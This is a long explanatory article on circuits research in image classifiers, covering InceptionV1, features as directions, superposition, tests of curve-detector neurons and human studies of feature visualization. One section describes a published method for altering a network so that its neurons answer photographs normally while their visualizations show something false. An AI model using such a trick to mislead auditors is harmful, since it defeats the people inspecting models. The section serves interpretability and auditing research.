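# Circuits in vision models: how features connect, and whether circuits form larger structures

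## What a feature, a weight and a circuit are in an image network

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each entry in a fixed list of classes, such as "zebra" or "sports car". For more than a decade the best classifiers have been neural networks. Training adjusts millions of numbers in the network, called weights, until it scores a large set of labelled pictures correctly. No programmer writes the rules for telling a zebra from a horse, so how the weights produce the scores is an open question. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies this question by working out what the parts of a trained network compute.

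The circuits programme is one branch of that field. Its researchers look for the visual properties that parts of a network detect, such as an edge, a curve or a dog's snout, and trace the weights that lead from one detector to the next. They call a detected property a feature and a connected group of features a circuit. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) set out the programme using examples from one network, InceptionV1.

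### From pixels to class scores

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, and much of the vocabulary of circuits comes from that design. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, built it for the 2014 ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The input is a square image of 224 by 224 pixels. It consists of three stacked grids of numbers, called channels, which hold each pixel's red, green and blue values.

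A layer turns one stack of grids into another. To make a single output channel, the network slides a filter, which is a small block of weights, across the input. At each position it multiplies every number under the filter by the matching weight, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. That last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. In symbols, the value of output channel j at position p is

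y_j(p) = max(0, b_j + Σ_i Σ_d W_ij(d) · x_i(p + d))

where x_i is input channel i, d runs over the positions inside the filter, W_ij(d) is the weight at that position and b_j is the constant. The ReLU looks trivial, but without it any stack of layers would collapse into one big weighted sum. And because the same filter passes over the whole picture, a channel detects the same pattern wherever it occurs. Circuits researchers therefore count a channel as one neuron, however many positions it covers. On the home page of its circuits series, Distill, an online machine-learning journal, puts InceptionV1 at around 10,000 neurons.

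Each layer works from the channels of the layer before it, so later neurons can respond to larger and more complicated patterns. Between some layers a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which halves the width and height of the grid. The grids shrink as the channels multiply:

| Layer | Grid of positions | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 112 × 112 | 64 |
| conv2d1 | 56 × 56 | 64 |
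| conv2d2 | 56 × 56 | 192 |
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 256 |
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 |
| mixed4a to mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 512 to 832 |
| mixed5a and mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 832 and 1,024 |

At the end, the network averages each of the 1,024 channels of mixed5b over its 49 positions. A final layer of weights turns those averages into 1,000 class scores. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

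The nine "mixed" layers are the Inception blocks that give the network its name. Each block has four parallel branches that take the same input. The first three use 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters, and the fourth pools first and then applies 1×1 filters. The block then stacks the four outputs together. The designers chose this structure so that the network would process the picture at several scales at once. In mixed3b the branches contribute 128, 192, 96 and 64 channels, and the name mixed3b_5x5 refers only to the third branch. Applied directly to the 256 channels of mixed3a, the 5×5 filters in mixed3b would need 614,400 weights. The designers therefore put a 1×1 layer, called a bottleneck, in front of them to reduce the 256 channels to 32, which brings the branch's total down to about 85,000 weights.

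Many newer image models are vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that this design could match or beat convolutional networks when trained on enough data. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, commonly 16 pixels on a side, and multiplies the pixels of each patch by a learned matrix to get a vector. It adds a vector that marks the patch's position, and puts an extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The class token's final state feeds the classifier. The vectors pass through alternating attention and MLP blocks. Each attention block contains several attention heads, which move information between patches, while each MLP block is a small two-layer network that processes each patch separately. Every block adds its output to the vector it received, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer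 Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. For circuits, the main difference from InceptionV1 is that a convolutional filter fixes in advance which positions can influence which, whereas an attention head computes this for each picture.

### Features as directions

The values of all 480 neurons of mixed3b at one position in the picture form a point in a space with 480 dimensions. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons. The simplest case is a single neuron, with weight one on itself and zero on the rest. Olah and colleagues define a feature as a scalar function of the input, meaning that it assigns one number to each picture, and they claim that a network's features correspond to directions. Often the direction is a single neuron, as with the curve detectors of mixed3b.

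*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to expect features to be directions in a layer's activity. A neuron begins by taking a weighted sum of the layer before it, so it can detect a property that lies along a direction in a single step and respond in proportion. A property stored in a nonlinear form would take several layers to extract. On this view the activity of a layer is a sum x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …, in which each w is the direction of a feature and each x is how strongly that feature is present. The features can still be very complicated functions of the pixels, because only the step from features to activity is linear.

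The same argument does not determine which directions a network will use. In a convolutional layer, the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with single neurons. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis. A transformer's residual stream has no privileged basis, because rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior. So there is little reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to mean anything, while it is at least reasonable to ask what a neuron in InceptionV1 detects.

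Researchers do not agree on what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. If any function of the input qualifies, then "cat plus car" is as much a feature as "cat", which seems wrong. If only properties that people understand qualify, the definition excludes useful properties that nobody has thought of yet. They worked with a third definition, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but they admitted that it is slightly circular and were hesitant to commit to it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, linear directions and the components of circuits among the things that researchers now call features, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

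### Circuits and their edges

In the 2020 definition, a circuit is a subgraph of the network. Its nodes are features, and each edge joins two features in adjacent layers and carries the weight between them. Olah and colleagues mostly studied circuits of fewer than a dozen features, but the definition doesn't limit their size.

When both nodes are neurons, the edge is simply a number that one can look up in the network's weights. When they are directions, one has to calculate it. Let W be the matrix of weights between two layers, with a row for each earlier neuron and a column for each later one, and write the two directions as row vectors n₁ and n₂. The edge is then

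n₁ W n₂ᵀ

which multiplies every weight by the share that each of its two neurons has in its direction, and adds up the results. Suppose that the earlier feature is 0.6 of neuron A plus 0.8 of neuron B, that the later feature is neuron C alone, and that the weights from A and B to C are 0.8 and 0.4. The edge is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.8. If n₁ and n₂ each pick out one neuron, the formula gives back the single entry of W. One complication is that the ReLU acts on neurons and not on directions, so when the later node mixes several neurons the formula describes what goes into them and only approximates what comes out.

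In a convolutional network, the edge between two neurons is a small grid of numbers. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) explain in *Visualizing Weights* that the weights between two convolutional layers form a four-dimensional array, indexed by horizontal offset, vertical offset, input channel and output channel. Choosing two neurons fixes the channels and leaves a grid of offsets, which is 5×5 between a neuron in mixed3a and one in mixed3b_5x5. A positive number in the top row means that the earlier feature excites the later one when it appears two steps above the centre, and a negative number means that it inhibits the later one. Because an edge can carry this spatial information, a car detector can respond to windows above wheels and ignore wheels above windows.

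The bottlenecks make connections harder to read. Between mixed3a and mixed3b_5x5, a layer compresses the input to 32 channels that are hard to interpret on their own. Researchers usually multiply the weights on either side of this layer and treat the product as one connection, which leaves out the ReLU in between. A single neuron in mixed3b_5x5 then has 256 incoming 5×5 grids of weights, or 6,400 weights in all. Researchers generally look at the largest and set aside the many small ones. Any circuit small enough to draw therefore omits some weights, and someone has to show that they don't matter much.

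"Circuit" has a somewhat different meaning in transformers. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) represent a vision transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks and whose edges are the contributions that one component passes to another through the residual stream. A circuit is a subset of those edges. It is faithful for a task, such as recognising zebras, if the network keeps its performance to within a small tolerance when only those edges carry the relevant signal. The nodes need not represent anything a person could name. The circuit is also specific to a task, whereas the curve circuit of InceptionV1 is a fixed part of the network, whatever the input image. Żukowska and colleagues class the earlier vision work as neuron-based and criticise it for not modelling connections. This is a little unfair to the 2020 definition, in which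 weighted connections make up half of a circuit, but nobody had mapped routes through the residual stream in this way.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Reading a circuit from the weights works best when each neuron detects one thing, but many neurons detect several. Neuron 55 of mixed4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether it was detecting some subtle quality that cats and cars share. They used feature visualization, which optimizes a picture until a chosen neuron responds strongly, and got whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. They call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic.

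Polysemantic neurons are a serious problem for interpreting circuits. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, there are 25 possible connections between meanings, but the network has only one weight, or one grid of weights, for all of them. The weight might be strongly positive because wheels help to detect cars. The same weight would also link the neurons' other meanings, such as fur and windows, even if the network has no use for that link. Nobody can tell from the weight alone which of the 25 connections the network uses.

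Olah and colleagues suggested that these neurons result from what they called superposition. They found a neuron in mixed4c that detects cars and little else, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Since the network had already separated cars from dogs, the mixing looked like a way to save neurons. It does little harm if cars and dogs seldom appear together.

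The general idea is that a layer stores more features than it has neurons. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can use these extra directions if it tolerates a slight overlap between features. The overlap causes interference, in which one active feature makes several others appear weakly active. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most pictures, interference is rare and a ReLU can often filter it out.

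For example, one dimension can store two features, the first as a positive number and the second as a negative one. If the first feature is present with strength 3 and the second is absent, the stored value h is 3. A neuron that computes max(0, h) correctly outputs 3 for the first feature, and a neuron that computes max(0, −h) correctly outputs 0 for the second. If the features are present together at strengths 3 and 2, h is 1, so the neurons output 1 and 0, which are both wrong. The scheme is therefore useful only when the features rarely occur together.

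Elhage and colleagues showed that such arrangements can arise from training alone. They trained small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the networks kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the networks stored four, in opposed pairs like the one above. At 90 percent, they stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. This proved that superposition happens in neural networks, but the researchers said it was very unclear how much of what they found in toy models would apply to real ones.

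*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, which early writing on circuits sometimes comes close to treating as the same thing. Suppose two neurons store two features along directions at right angles to each other, both turned 45 degrees away from the neurons' axes. Each neuron responds to both features, so it is polysemantic. But there are only as many features as dimensions, the directions don't overlap, and turning the axes back would give two clean detectors. Shi and colleagues reserve "superposition" for directions that do overlap and from which a decoder can still read each feature to a given accuracy. That accuracy depends heavily on the decoder. For two very sparse features in one dimension, a ReLU recovers nearly all the variation in both, while every linear decoder misses at least half of the variation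 in each. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. In either case, the remedy is to look for better directions than the neurons provide. Sparse autoencoders do this by learning a dictionary that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few active features.

### The 2020 essay and the Distill thread

Olah began trying to explain neurons by their weights in 2018 and built several tools to do so. Gabriel Goh then found the first pattern of connections that recurs across circuits, and Nick Cammarata went on to study larger and deeper circuits and to examine curve detectors in detail. Olah presented the ideas in a keynote at VISxAI 2019, a workshop on visualization and AI. The essay came out on 10 March 2020, when all six authors were at OpenAI.

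"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" makes three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits. The paper also claims that people can rigorously study and understand both features and circuits. This was the contentious part, because many researchers doubted that neurons deep inside a network track anything meaningful. The third claim, universality, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". The paper describes its evidence for universality as anecdotal. It suggests that circuits research could survive if universality were false, but would then have to concentrate on a few important models.

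Olah and colleagues called their claims speculative and modeled their form on three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann claimed that the cell is the unit of structure and organization in living things, that it is both a distinct entity and a building block of organisms, and that cells form freely, much as crystals do. The first two are still part of modern cell theory, but the third was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues took this as a reason to state a strong claim plainly even when it might fail.

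The essay opened a "thread" in Distill, a series of short articles on single circuits or small groups of features, with commentary from experts in neighbouring fields and an open discussion channel. Distill described the contents as early-stage exploratory research. The series ran to nine articles, ending with *Weight Banding* (2021) on 8 April 2021. That July the journal's volunteer editors, several of them burnt out, announced in Distill (2021) a hiatus that might become permanent, though they let existing threads continue. Olah had by then moved to Anthropic, where he and others began a successor series on transformer language models in December 2021. Work on images continued elsewhere, more slowly. In October 2026, *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) described the mechanistic study of vision transformers as still emerging.

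One question throughout this work is whether the circuit is a sound unit of explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites an alternative from the 1990s, when studies explained recurrent networks, which read their input step by step, as machines that move between a finite number of states. Olah and colleagues defended circuits because claims about them can be proved wrong. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights change. They conceded that such rigorous claims about a few neurons cover far less than claims about what the whole model does, but they hoped that, with enough effort, claims about the whole model could be broken down into claims about a few neurons.

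The other question is whether circuits combine into something larger. Schwann's second claim, that cells are also building blocks, has no counterpart among the three claims of 2020. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) asked whether networks contain structures larger than circuits, as bodies contain organs. If they don't, anyone who wants to understand a network of 10,000 neurons may have to study it a dozen neurons at a time.

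## Testing what a feature responds to

People label each node in a circuit diagram, and those labels need evidence of their own. If the neuron labelled "wheel" responds to any round object, an account of how a car detector combines windows with wheels is wrong, even if every weight in the diagram is correct.

The circuits researchers ran an especially long series of tests on whether ten neurons in layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 detect curves. These neurons respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different angle. The researchers chose them because they fall between edge detectors in early layers, which hardly anyone disputes, and neurons for ears or faces, which many doubt. Curves are also easy to draw, which makes it simple to create test images. The work took months instead of the week the researchers expected, and much of it concerns a single neuron,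 3b:379 (channel 379 of mixed3b).

### What "detects curves" could mean

The researchers separated four of the claims contained in the statement that 3b:379 detects curves. Causality means that curves themselves make the neuron fire, rather than something that tends to appear alongside them. Generality means that it responds to many sorts of curve, over a wide range of radii and regardless of brightness, texture and colour. Purity means that it has no second function, so it isn't polysemantic. The family claim is that the curve-detecting neurons together cover every orientation.

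A neuron can meet one of these claims and fail another. Clocks appear in many of the photographs that most strongly excite 3b:379. A neuron that detected clock faces would fire at many pictures containing curves, but it would fail the causality claim because the curves would not be what made it fire. A neuron that detected both curves and fur would meet the causality claim but fail the purity claim, because it would also fire at fur.

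Olah and colleagues offered seven arguments that the label is right. Three depend on the neuron's connections, which the next section covers. The other four depend only on how the neuron responds to pictures optimized to excite it, photographs, drawings, and rotated photographs.

### Optimized images

Feature visualization starts from random noise. A program calculates how a small change to each pixel would change the neuron's activation, adjusts all the pixels to raise it, and repeats this many times. Without constraints, the result usually still looks like noise to a person, so researchers constrain the process, for instance by shifting and rotating the image slightly between steps.

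For 3b:379, the procedure reliably produces a curve at one angle. The picture also has contrasting colours on either side of the curve and short perpendicular strokes along it, so the label "curve detector" is a slight simplification. The researchers call the strokes combing and considered several explanations for them without settling on one. The strokes might reflect wheel spokes and clock markings, or they might just be a side effect of a convenient way to build a curve detector.

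The researchers also optimized several images at once while favoring differences between them, and still got only curves. This is evidence against the kind of polysemanticity seen in the mixed4e neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

Olah and colleagues consider feature visualization causal evidence, since everything in the optimized image is there because it made the neuron fire more. In photographs, by contrast, a dog's eye nearly always appears with a dog's face, so they can't show which of the two a neuron responds to. But an optimized image only shows what makes the neuron fire most strongly. If 3b:379 also responded weakly to something unrelated to curves, its visualization might look the same.

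### Photographs across the whole range

To see the rest of the range, the researchers recorded the neuron's response to ImageNet photographs. They looked at the value before the ReLU, because this shows how close the neuron came to firing. The mean is about −200, and the neuron fires in only 11 percent of cases. When it does fire it usually fires weakly, and the frequency of a response falls roughly exponentially with its strength. Random samples from different parts of the range showed a clear pattern:

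| Response before the ReLU | Typical images |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves much like the one in the feature visualization |
| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves, for example too flat or at the wrong angle |
| Near zero | Straight lines, images without arcs, and some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's own angle |

A photograph contains many things besides a curve, so the neuron might have been responding to something else, especially in the photographs of clocks. To check, the researchers used attribution, which divides a neuron's response among its inputs. If one ignores the extra ReLU in the bottleneck, the neuron's value before its own ReLU is a weighted sum of activity in mixed3a, so each earlier neuron's share is its activity multiplied by its weight. The researchers turned these shares back into pictures and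 found that the curved edges in the photographs accounted for the response.

Nick Cammarata then labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to them. He drew a fixed number of images from each band of activation and sorted them into four groups: curves at roughly the neuron's angle, imperfect curves, images with no curve, and curves more than 45 degrees from the neuron's angle. The groups separated cleanly by activation, and nearly all the images with high activations were curves.

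In the middle of the range, Cammarata had put many images that made the neuron fire into the "no curve" group. Attribution suggested that a lot of these contained faint curves he had missed. After looking at hundreds of curves, he had also begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether some of the subtle curves were real. The researchers concluded that the neuron detects curves better than a person does in such cases. They may be right, but their argument is somewhat circular because it uses the network's own weights to overrule the human labels that were supposed to test the neuron.

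A more serious difficulty is that strong responses are too rare to show up on an ordinary plot of how often each response occurs. Most of the images that would count as curves by Cammarata's labels make the neuron fire weakly or not at all. The researchers attribute this partly to labelling errors. The neuron doesn't fire in 89 percent of cases, so if a labeller wrongly saw a curve in one in a hundred of those, the errors would make up nearly 0.9 percent of the dataset and could easily outnumber the strong responses. The researchers therefore did not report what fraction of all curves the neuron detects.

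They used another measure instead, the contribution to expected value. If a response of strength a occurs with probability p(a), its contribution to the neuron's average output is

a × p(a)

A response of 500 that occurs once in a thousand images contributes 0.5, as much as a response of 5 that occurs once in ten. This seems a reasonable way to compare rare strong responses with common weak ones, since later layers receive the neuron's output multiplied by a weight. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 percent of 3b:379's response. The researchers attributed the other 45 percent to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire, but they relied on one person's labels, which is weak evidence for dismissing so large a share.

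### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

Researchers tested the claim that curve detectors form a family fairly directly. They took photographs that excite one curve detector, rotated them in small steps and recorded all the curve detectors in the layer at each step. Each neuron's response rises and falls in a bell shape around its own angle, and as one neuron's response fades, the neuron for the next angle starts to fire. This would be hard to explain if the neurons detected unrelated things that happened to involve curves. There are gaps at some angles, but neurons that respond to two orientations at once partly fill them.

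The same measurement can reveal a secondary response. Some curve detectors in mixed3a, the layer before mixed3b, also respond weakly to curves 180 degrees away from their main angle, which the researchers call echoes. The curve detectors in mixed3b don't have these echoes.

Photographs aren't labelled with their curvature, so the researchers also drew their own curves, following similar experiments on curve-selective cells in animals. They varied the angle and curvature together and plotted the neurons' responses to every combination. Some of these plain drawings produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the average response to ImageNet images. The strongest responses came from drawings with about the same angle and curvature as the neuron's feature visualization. Changing the colours or filling in the shapes made little difference.

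The drawings showed that the neurons respond to curves with a wide range of radii. They even respond somewhat to straight edges, which are curves of infinite radius, within a narrow band of angles. To test whether the neurons respond to any shape that points the right way, the researchers drew pairs of straight lines that met at a corner. A curve detector fired when either line ran in the direction of its curve, and more strongly when both lines together roughly fitted the curve. The researchers then rounded the corners in stages. The strongest response grew with each stage, so roundness itself matters.

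The drawings showed that the neurons are fragile. Some changes in angle or curvature that a person can barely see shift the response by several standard deviations. Edge detectors as early as the second layer are fragile in the same way. These experiments varied only two properties, so a search over all the pixels would probably find far worse cases. A curve detector therefore responds to curves in general, but it may not respond to a particular curve even if it responded to one that looks the same.

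A single test can also lead to the wrong label. In the rotation test, neuron 406 of mixed4a, one layer later, looks like a detector for upward curves, with puzzling responses at two other angles. In photographs, it fires at the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so "tilted circle in three dimensions" describes it better than "curve". The researchers cited this neuron as an example of how subjective labels can be.

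Few neurons are studied this closely. Olah and colleagues consider feature visualization and dataset photographs on their own quite a strong argument for a label, and the curve researchers felt they had understood the basics of curve detectors at first glance. If most labels in a circuit rest on these two kinds of picture, it matters how much people can learn from them.

### How well people can predict a neuron from pictures

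The standard way to measure this in psychology is to give people the pictures and see whether they can predict what the neuron will do. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) did this with InceptionV1, first with 10 participants and then with 23. Each participant saw reference images for one neuron, and then two new photographs. They had to say which photograph excited the neuron very strongly and which very little, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

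Participants chose correctly 82 percent of the time with feature visualizations as references. With ordinary photographs that excite the neuron, which were meant as a simple baseline, they reached 92 percent and were also faster and more confident. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, as readers of many papers do, the scores fell to 65 percent for a visualization and 73 percent for a photograph. Participants who knew the technique did no better than the others. Participants also did not score significantly higher on neurons that researchers had picked out as especially interpretable than on random ones, which suggests that the circuits programme's published examples were not unusually easy.

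Testing people on new photographs may have favoured reference photographs over feature visualizations, since one photograph tends to look like another. Feature visualization was supposed to be especially useful because it isolates what causes a neuron to respond. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly excites a neuron in InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. One patch reduced the neuron's activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that still excited the neuron more, which should be easy for someone who knows what the neuron responds to.

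The experiment tested 323 people recruited through the online job marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. Those who saw no reference images got 60 percent right, probably in part because anyone can guess that covering the main object matters more than covering the sky. Those who saw feature visualizations got 68 percent right, and those who saw photographs, blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and visualizations got 66 to 67 percent. So visualizations helped a little, but there was no sign that they helped people understand causes better than photographs did.

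These results concern what people learn from a visualization, not whether it is accurate. A visualization could show precisely what excites a neuron and still confuse most viewers. Because people label nodes by interpreting such visualizations, even an accurate one could lead to a wrong label.

### Larger models and harder questions

InceptionV1 is a small network by current standards. Larger networks might be easier to interpret, because a layer with more neurons can represent more features without superposition. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this with the two-photograph task. They compared nine networks, from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network with 89 million. Some of the networks were trained on 400 million images instead of the usual one million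 or so. More than 1,900 people judged 767 neurons and other units.

With photographs as references, people scored about 80 percent for all nine networks. Neither a bigger network nor a bigger dataset helped, and people scored slightly lower for the most recent designs than for InceptionV1. Visualizations were again less useful than photographs in every network where the researchers tried them. The researchers did not test visualizations for vision transformers because they could not find a sound way to make them.

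The 80 percent score came from the easiest version of the task the researchers could make, with new photographs taken from the very ends of the neuron's range. For two of the networks, they repeated the experiment with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of activation, which is still a strong response. Scores fell sharply, and people who had feature visualizations as references did little better than chance. The researchers also checked whether the neurons behaved differently at these levels, for example by responding to a second kind of object, and found no separate cluster of responses that would suggest this. People who could recognize the images that activate a neuron most strongly did not know much about the rest of its behaviour, which is a good reason to study the whole range, as in the study of 3b:379.

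In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that estimates how similar two images would look to a person. Its scores correlated at 0.80 with human scores for individual units. They also tested units that the program rated as very easy or very hard to interpret on 236 new people, whose scores matched the predictions well. The researchers then applied the program to more than 70 million units in 835 networks. InceptionV1 was the most interpretable, and networks that classified images more accurately tended to score lower. InceptionV1 is therefore a favourable but unrepresentative network for circuits research, and success in labelling its neurons is rather weak evidence of how well the same approach would work on other networks.

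In all these comparisons, participants can sometimes pass the two-photograph task without recognizing the feature. If a neuron detects fish scales, its strongest images all show fish and its weakest might all show dogs, so a participant can match fish with fish and never notice the scales. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, reduced this problem by taking both sets of reference images from similar categories. In experiments with 481 people, they also compared neurons with directions that an algorithm had learned from the activity of the same layer. For ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, people scored 76.2 percent on neurons and 85.1 percent on learned directions. For VGG16, an older network, the scores were closer, at 77.1 and 81.5 percent. The advantage of learned directions grew with depth, so single neurons are probably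 least misleading in early layers, where curve detectors are found. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found a similar result for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, in which the better alternative to neurons was the layer's principal components, the directions along which its activity varies most.

Some of the flaw remained. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) reran the original task but replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the neuron's range, which carry almost no information about it. People should have scored 50 percent. They scored 60.0 percent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer, apparently because they could still work out from the weakest images what the neuron did *not* respond to. In the 2023 comparison, ResNet-50 had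 scored 83 percent and the same transformer 80. Measured from the new baselines, the transformer is ahead, at more than 26 points above its baseline compared with 23 for ResNet-50. Nobody ran this control on InceptionV1, so its scores may be too high by an unknown amount. This matters less for the comparison between photographs and visualizations, since both were used on the same network.

Colin and colleagues replaced the task with two in which people can't succeed by eliminating a wrong answer. In one, people click on the part of a new photograph where they expect the feature to respond. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers, and 377 people passed the quality checks. On the clicking task, where 50 is chance and 100 is the maximum, features from an ordinary transformer trained to classify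 images scored 86. Those from four newer general-purpose models of about the same size scored between 71 and 80. It is hard to say why with only six models, but features that respond to a small, definite area were generally easier to understand than diffuse ones.

When people label features by eye, their confidence seems to be a poor test of whether they have understood the feature. People felt most confident in their descriptions of features from DINOv2, a model that learns from images without labels. Yet DINOv2 came last on the clicking task, and different people's descriptions of its features agreed least.

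### Misleading visualizations

The problems so far have come from people misreading visualizations. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann et al., 2023) examines whether the visualizations themselves can be wrong. It describes altering InceptionV1 so that its neurons respond normally to photographs but produce false visualizations.

The trick works because an image in the middle of being optimized never looks like a photograph, so a small classifier can tell the two apart. Take a neuron F that responds to feathers and a neuron D that responds to donuts, and let the classifier's output E be 1 for photographs and 0 for everything else. With a large constant k, the added neurons compute

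B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A equals F, which means the new neuron A responds to feathers. During feature visualization, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D, and the visualization shows a donut. Geirhos and colleagues made this change to every neuron in the last layer, and could make a neuron's visualization show the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. A different method, applied to ResNet-50, gave all 512 neurons in one layer nearly the same visualization without changing the network's accuracy.

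This is mainly a warning to auditors who examine somebody else's model, since nobody tampered with the InceptionV1 that the circuits researchers studied. The experiment on the unaltered network is more relevant to circuits. If the visualization of a class such as "cat" shows what the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons throughout the network as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues measured this layer by layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third.

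This is strong evidence against treating a class visualization as a picture of how the network handles photographs. It applies less clearly to the curve detectors in mixed3b. The researchers tested only neurons in the last layer, where they already knew what each one should respond to, and a visualization there has far more layers in which errors can arise than one in mixed3b. No one has yet run this check on early neurons, so it is unknown whether they would pass.

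Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on how well a neuron's responses can be predicted from only the images that excite it most and least, and how strongly they do so. Guessing the midpoint between the two extremes for any other image is never off by more than half the range, and no method can guarantee a smaller error. For any neuron, there is another possible neuron with the same two extreme images for which the prediction will miss by at least half the range on some image. This holds for neural networks in general, and even for much simpler functions. The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't show that trained neurons are this unpredictable. But it does mean that confidence in a visualization has to come from some other knowledge about the neuron. The researchers recommend using visualizations to explore a network and form hypotheses, but not to confirm them.

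Newer methods try to improve the pictures. *VITAL* (2025) matches the statistics of the synthetic image to those of real images, and people in two user studies found the results easier to understand. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that hand-designed constraints may bias what the picture shows, and proposes a method called EnergyDPS to avoid this. Such methods may well help people read visualizations, but they can't remove the limit in the theorem as long as they show only what excites a neuron most.

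### Which claims about curve detectors hold up

The theorem also explains why the label "curve detector" is better supported than most neuron labels. The researchers measured the neurons' responses to drawings of known shape and to photographs from the whole range of activation, not just the extremes, which provides the information that a visualization leaves out.

Drawings of curves show that curves cause the neuron to respond, although the researchers relied on feature visualization to establish this. When someone draws a curve on a plain background, the neuron's response jumps, and the picture contains no clock or wheel that could have caused it. The response also changes in an orderly way as the angle and curvature change. Feature visualization and attribution support the same conclusion, but the drawings are better evidence because they don't depend on an optimizer or on which objects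 happen to appear together in ImageNet.

The claim that the neurons form a family is similarly secure. Rotated photographs and drawn curves both show neighbouring neurons taking over from each other as the angle changes, though there are gaps at certain angles. The claim that the neurons respond to curves in general needs a larger reservation. Both the drawings and the photographs show that colour and radius make little difference on the whole, but because the response is fragile, this holds for curves on average and not for every curve.

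Purity is the weakest of the four. Visualizations and the photographs that strongly excite 3b:379 make it unlikely that any other stimulus excites it as much as a curve does. For weak responses, the evidence is one person's labels and an attribution method that corrects them in favour of purity, and 45 percent of the neuron's output comes from images he did not label as curves. Olah and colleagues allow that a second kind of stimulus might exist if it is rare or has only a weak effect. No finite set of test images can rule one out, but it would have to act through the neuron's incoming weights, which can all be inspected.

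## Reading a computation from the weights

Anyone with a copy of InceptionV1 can look up every weight that leads into a neuron such as 3b:379. Neuroscientists can rarely do the same, because maps of the brain's wiring show which cells connect but not whether a connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly. *Visualizing Weights* notes that hardly anyone had examined the weights of image networks beyond the first layer. First-layer weights multiply red, green or blue values, so each filter can be displayed as a small picture. Later layers are harder to read because their inputs are hundreds of channels with no obvious meaning, and the connection between two interesting neurons often runs through another layer.

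### From a sum to a diagram

Without its ReLU, the formula for a convolutional neuron is a plain sum:

z_j(p) = b_j + Σ_i Σ_d W_ij(d) · x_i(p + d)

Each input adds its weight times its activity to a constant b_j, called the bias. Activity after a ReLU is never negative, so an active input pushes the neuron towards firing if its weight is positive and away from firing if its weight is negative.

Attribution, as in *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), uses these products for one photograph at a time. A circuit diagram uses only the weights, so it shows what each input would do if it were active, but not how often it is active. A large weight from a neuron that almost never fires may matter less than a modest weight from one that fires often.

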